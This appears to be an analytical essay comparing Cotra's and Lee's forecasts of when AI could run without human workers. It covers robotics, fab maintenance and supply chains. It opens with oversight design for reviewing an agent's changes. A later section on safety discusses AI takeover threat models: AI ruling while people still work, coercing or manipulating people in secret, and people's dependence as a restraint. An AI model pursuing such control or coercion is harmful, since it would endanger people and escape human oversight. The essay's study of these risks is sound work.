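| A faster kernel with small rounding differences | Tests on inputs the agent hasn't seen, with separate timing | Set the tolerance, inspect surprising gains, sample the rest |
| A scheduling rule or setting that is easy to undo | Trial on a few machines, with automatic reversal | Decide what counts as harm, sample the results |
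| A new research method | Repeated experiments, AI reviews | Judge whether it answers the question |
| A circuit about to go to manufacture | Simulation, formal and layout checks | Review before tape-out |
| A change to the tests, the checker or the agent's permissions | Whatever the agent can't alter | Read every one |

Sampling is a poor way to find individual faults. In the example, the first checker removes nine changes, and one of the roughly 990 that remain is harmful. A person who reads 100 of those at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding it. Sampling is more useful for learning what kinds of mistake the checker misses.

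Engineers can measure how often the checker misses harmful changes by planting faults, much as Efroni plants loopholes. If they mix in 100 known harmful changes and the checker catches 90, it probably catches between 83 and 94 percent of faults of those kinds. Planted faults cover only the mistakes someone has thought of, so the company still needs people to read some ordinary changes.

Changes to the checks themselves deserve the most attention, because every later decision depends on those checks. These changes should also be few enough for people to review without rushing. If one change in 100 affects the tests, the tolerances or the agent's permissions, people have to read only ten of every 1,000.

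## When might AI no longer need people, and why do forecasters disagree?

Few people have put a date on self-sufficient AI. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that it might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. By that forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep running and growing for centuries. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

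Simply waiting to see who is right would take a long time and settle little. Suppose someone thinks the two forecasts are equally good, and by 2036 self-sufficient AI hasn't arrived. Cotra's forecast gave that outcome a chance of a little under 50 percent, while Lee's gave it at least 90 percent. The probability that Cotra's was the better forecast would then be about

0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36 percent.

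After ten years, this person's estimate would have fallen only from 50 to 36 percent. The assumptions behind the forecasts are more useful because people can check some of them much sooner.

### Forecasts of other events

Most forecasts about powerful AI don't predict when it will no longer need people. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) extrapolates current trends to a "digital worker" that could do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent. Both could happen while people still did nearly all the repairs in chip factories and power stations.

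Cotra's six milestones separate research from production for this reason. In her Planned Obsolescence post, she expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years. She wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had, but she thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks without people. Parity could take another couple of years, and supremacy one more, so AI research would reach all three thresholds in about five years. AI production would follow, which Cotra thinks would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots and other machines for it to control. Lee expects this installation and building to take decades.

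Davidson and Hadshar also expect AI to automate physical work later than AI research. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, office work leaves more records for AI to learn from, and software avoids many of the difficulties of the physical world. A company can also run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it has trained one, while building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

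In June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, answered *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* with a combined estimate of August 2030 for robots working without help. For general-purpose robots that can build a small house, 16 forecasters gave August 2032. Neither of these physical skills would come close to making AI self-sufficient. One reason forecasters gave for an early date on the computer question was that the components are standardised, but someone still has to make them.

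Expectations for cheap robots have risen quickly. In November 2025, forecasters gave a 50 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would go on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the figure on Metaculus was 74 percent.

Forecasters expect robots much later for tasks where mistakes matter more. Related forecasts listed with Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) give 2032 for a reliable, general household robot, but 2041 for one that can safely change a baby's nappy. Maintaining a chip factory also leaves little room for mistakes.

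### How quickly can AI learn an unfamiliar job?

Cotra expects automated AI research to produce systems that can learn a skill from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. That would make rare repairs much easier to learn. Suppose a certain valve fails five times a year across all the fabs that share their records. Collecting 10,000 examples of the repair would take 2,000 years, but a system that needed only ten could learn it in two years.

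In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agrees that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but he thinks it will often have to learn this while doing real work inside organisations. Companies would then have to wait for the cases to come up, and people may not want to put up with the AI's mistakes in the meantime.

Lee's example is the self-driving car company Waymo. Ten years ago, he says, its software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99 percent. That meant cutting failures by a factor of 100. If failures halved every year, it would take

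log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years,

and if they halved every two years, it would take 13. A forecaster who knew only that the software was improving could easily be wrong by several years.

Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AI has since progressed fastest where feedback is plentiful. Programs can check code automatically, for example, so a model can practise on a huge number of coding problems. Wiblin also cites METR's rule of thumb that when a model succeeds half the time overall on a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

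Some robot tasks give quick feedback too. Xiao and colleagues' agents could check within seconds whether a pin was in its hole. But when a robot fits a seal, it may take weeks to find out whether the seal holds. A fab needs both kinds of task done, and I expect robots to learn the first kind much sooner.

Binder expects very fast growth once AI can do people's jobs, but writes that current systems are not close to being able to do them and have so far failed to take over even Binder's own job.

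### How long would it take to build enough robots?

Cotra doubts that regulation, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry is not heavily regulated, its companies like new technology, and AI companies could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. Earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work, so newer ones would be easy to add.

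GlobalFoundries' experience with the robot Spot is weak evidence against such a short delay. The company had used Spot in Vermont for about four years before two of the robots began inspections in Singapore. But a robot that could do all the maintenance would save much more than one that only inspects, so it might spread faster.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that a robot was good enough and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that growth is fairly predictable once it has started, though he thinks repairs are a separate problem. They disagree about whether that growth has started, because Cotra thinks today's humanoids may already have good enough bodies.

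The table shows how much this matters by giving the year in which the total number of robots would reach each level if production doubled every year and no robots wore out. The middle column starts with the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate factories made in 2025. The last column assumes that factories make the first 1,000 good enough robots in 2030.

| Robots needed | If today's humanoids count | If the first good ones come in 2030 |
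|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2034 | 2043 |
| 100 million | 2037 | 2046 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2049 |

Needing 100 times as many robots adds only six years, while starting again in 2030 adds nine. The middle column roughly fits Cotra's forecast if 10 million robots are enough. The last column fits Lee's view that 20 years is the shortest plausible time.

Production could also double faster than once a year. Extending the recent growth in humanoids would give about 75 million by 2031, though Denain and Rivière consider this much more speculative than their projections for other robots.

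### Would profit automate every link?

AI companies already have a strong reason to want more chips. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026, even though better chips were available. The number of chip-printing machines in operation grows only about 20 percent a year. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects computing power to become much more expensive, then fall in price once robots have taken over much of the supply chain.

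High prices encourage companies to remove whatever limits production, but that limit may not be a shortage of technicians. Collier asked Cotra about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where the incentive to automate may be even weaker. Cotra again pointed to general-purpose robots, because a supplier too small to afford a specialized machine could buy a robot that could already do the job.

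Money for those robots may well be available. Metaculus forecasters give an 80 percent chance that a company, state or other organisation will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031.

But companies would not profit from making a supply chain able to run after all its customers had died, so they might keep their last few workers and never meet Cotra's definition.

### Could a new technology bypass the chain?

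Cotra's forecast rests only partly on robots. She can imagine very intelligent AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories, and eventually producing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. AIs that could run on these machines, or use them to build what they needed, might not need today's fabs.

Davidson and Hadshar expect smaller machines to copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface for their volume through which to take in raw materials. A cube with sides of length *L* has a surface of 6*L*² and a volume of *L*³, so its surface per unit of volume is 6/*L*. A cube one tenth as wide has ten times as much surface per unit of volume.

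A gram of these machines would have to double 40 times to reach a million tonnes. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions. At that speed, 40 doublings would take 4.6 years, or 80 days if each doubling took two days. So if AI could invent such machines and keep them supplied, building up large numbers might not take long, but the invention itself is harder to forecast.

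Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way to do without people, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere close to making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Lee also doesn't think anyone knows how to manufacture something that heals the way a cut finger does.

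Neither of them gives a separate probability for this route, but even a modest one could matter. Suppose robots had a 40 percent chance of making AI self-sufficient by 2036, and the biological route had an independent 20 percent chance. Together they would give

1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52 percent.

Someone who doubts that robots will be ready in time could therefore still agree with Cotra's forecast. But there is little evidence to base the 20 percent on, since no AI system has yet been far more intelligent than the best human scientists at this kind of work.

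### How many people would AI need, and what would they have to know?

Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She would like someone to map the whole chain, work out how many people could be removed from it without harming the AIs, and track how many are still needed over time. If that number fell steadily from 30 million in January 2026 to 1,000 by January 2036, it would halve about every eight months.

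The count of workers should be for an AI population of fixed size. Otherwise, a boom in data centres could raise the count even while each AI came to need fewer workers. The count should also leave out workers whose jobs serve only other people, such as those who make chips for washing machines.

Cotra thinks that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of people to do the odd jobs around them. Lee doubts it, partly because the jobs are spread across countries, and a worker in one country can't help with a task in another. He isn't sure whether the number of people needed would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

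The people might not need much expertise. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches what they do and gives each worker specific advice. It also uses the recordings to improve how the factory works, and adjusts everyone's plans when part of a project runs late. This requires no new robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before fully automated factories.

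Lee agrees that this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He says an AI model could then, in theory, make all of a society's important decisions and tell people through earpieces exactly what to do. He thinks this would still require tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't accept it.

A worker could follow AI instructions through an earpiece to turn the right bolt, but would still need practice to polish a mirror or make a good weld. AI instructions would therefore replace some kinds of expertise sooner than others. If the remaining jobs only required following instructions, a supply chain that needed 10,000 people could recruit them from billions, whereas one that depends on 10,000 experts stops if they leave.

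### Does needing people make AI safe?

Cotra is interested in self-sufficiency mainly because of the risk that AI systems with harmful goals could kill everyone. If they did so while they still needed people, they would destroy themselves too. AI Impacts, a research group, makes the same argument and estimates that a GPU works for about five to seven years.

AI systems' reliance on people for electricity is probably a stronger protection than the limited lifetime of their chips. Wiblin reports that companies still use many AI chips at full capacity six to eight years after they were made. Without people, the electricity would probably fail much sooner than that, unless the AI systems had prepared for it.

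This would restrain only an AI system that aimed to keep running and understood what it depended on. It wouldn't prevent an accident or stop a system that put another goal ahead of its own survival. It would also protect only as many people as AI needed. If AI needed 50 million people, that would be about 0.6 percent of the 8.2 billion now alive.

AI could also take control without being self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world securely while people still did essential physical work. Governments, for example, have always depended on farmers without ceding control to them. AI systems might also manipulate or force people into building whatever they lacked, perhaps in secret, as in the scenario *AI 2027*.

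Cotra cares a great deal about whether an AI system would need a million people, 100,000 or 1,000. To keep a million workers at their jobs, it would need something like the power of a government. If it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of volunteers or coerced workers might be enough. She argues against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before introducing measures to control it.

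### What to watch

Cotra and Lee largely agree on which developments in robotics would change their minds. The table adds some thresholds that would help distinguish between their forecasts over the next several years.

| What to measure | Where it stands | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed to support a fixed AI population | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | Halves every year or faster | Stays in the millions |
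| Humanoids made each year | 16,000 in 2025 | Keeps doubling, with most doing paid work | Levels off as buyers choose simpler machines |
| Precision gears for robot joints | Enough for 500,000 humanoids a year | Output up tenfold or more by 2030 | Output up fourfold or less by 2030 |
| Robot repairs | Little public data | Robots work for months between repairs | Robots often break down within days |
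| Routine fab maintenance | Mostly manual | Robots do most of it by the early 2030s | People still do most of it in the late 2030s |

Denain and Rivière expect gear output to grow about fourfold by 2030 on current plans, and 10-fold to 30-fold if demand for robots surges. Gear makers have to expand before robot makers can, so their orders should give an early indication of growth in robot production.

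The first measure is the most direct, but it is hard to get because nobody can remove all the workers from a fab. Strikes and epidemics are a partial test. If half of a fab's technicians stayed away for a month and output hardly fell, the fab would need fewer people than it employs. But a month is too short to show whether the fab could run without those technicians for years, and managers often fill in during a strike.

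A trial could also measure how much expertise AI can replace. A fab could have AI guide newcomers through cameras and earpieces, then compare their work with that of technicians who have had the usual two years of training. If the newcomers did as well after a few weeks, the supply chain could need fewer experts long before it needed fewer people.

These measures would give little warning of the biological route. An early sign of that route would be a microscopic machine that could copy itself from simple ingredients and then follow instructions to build something else.
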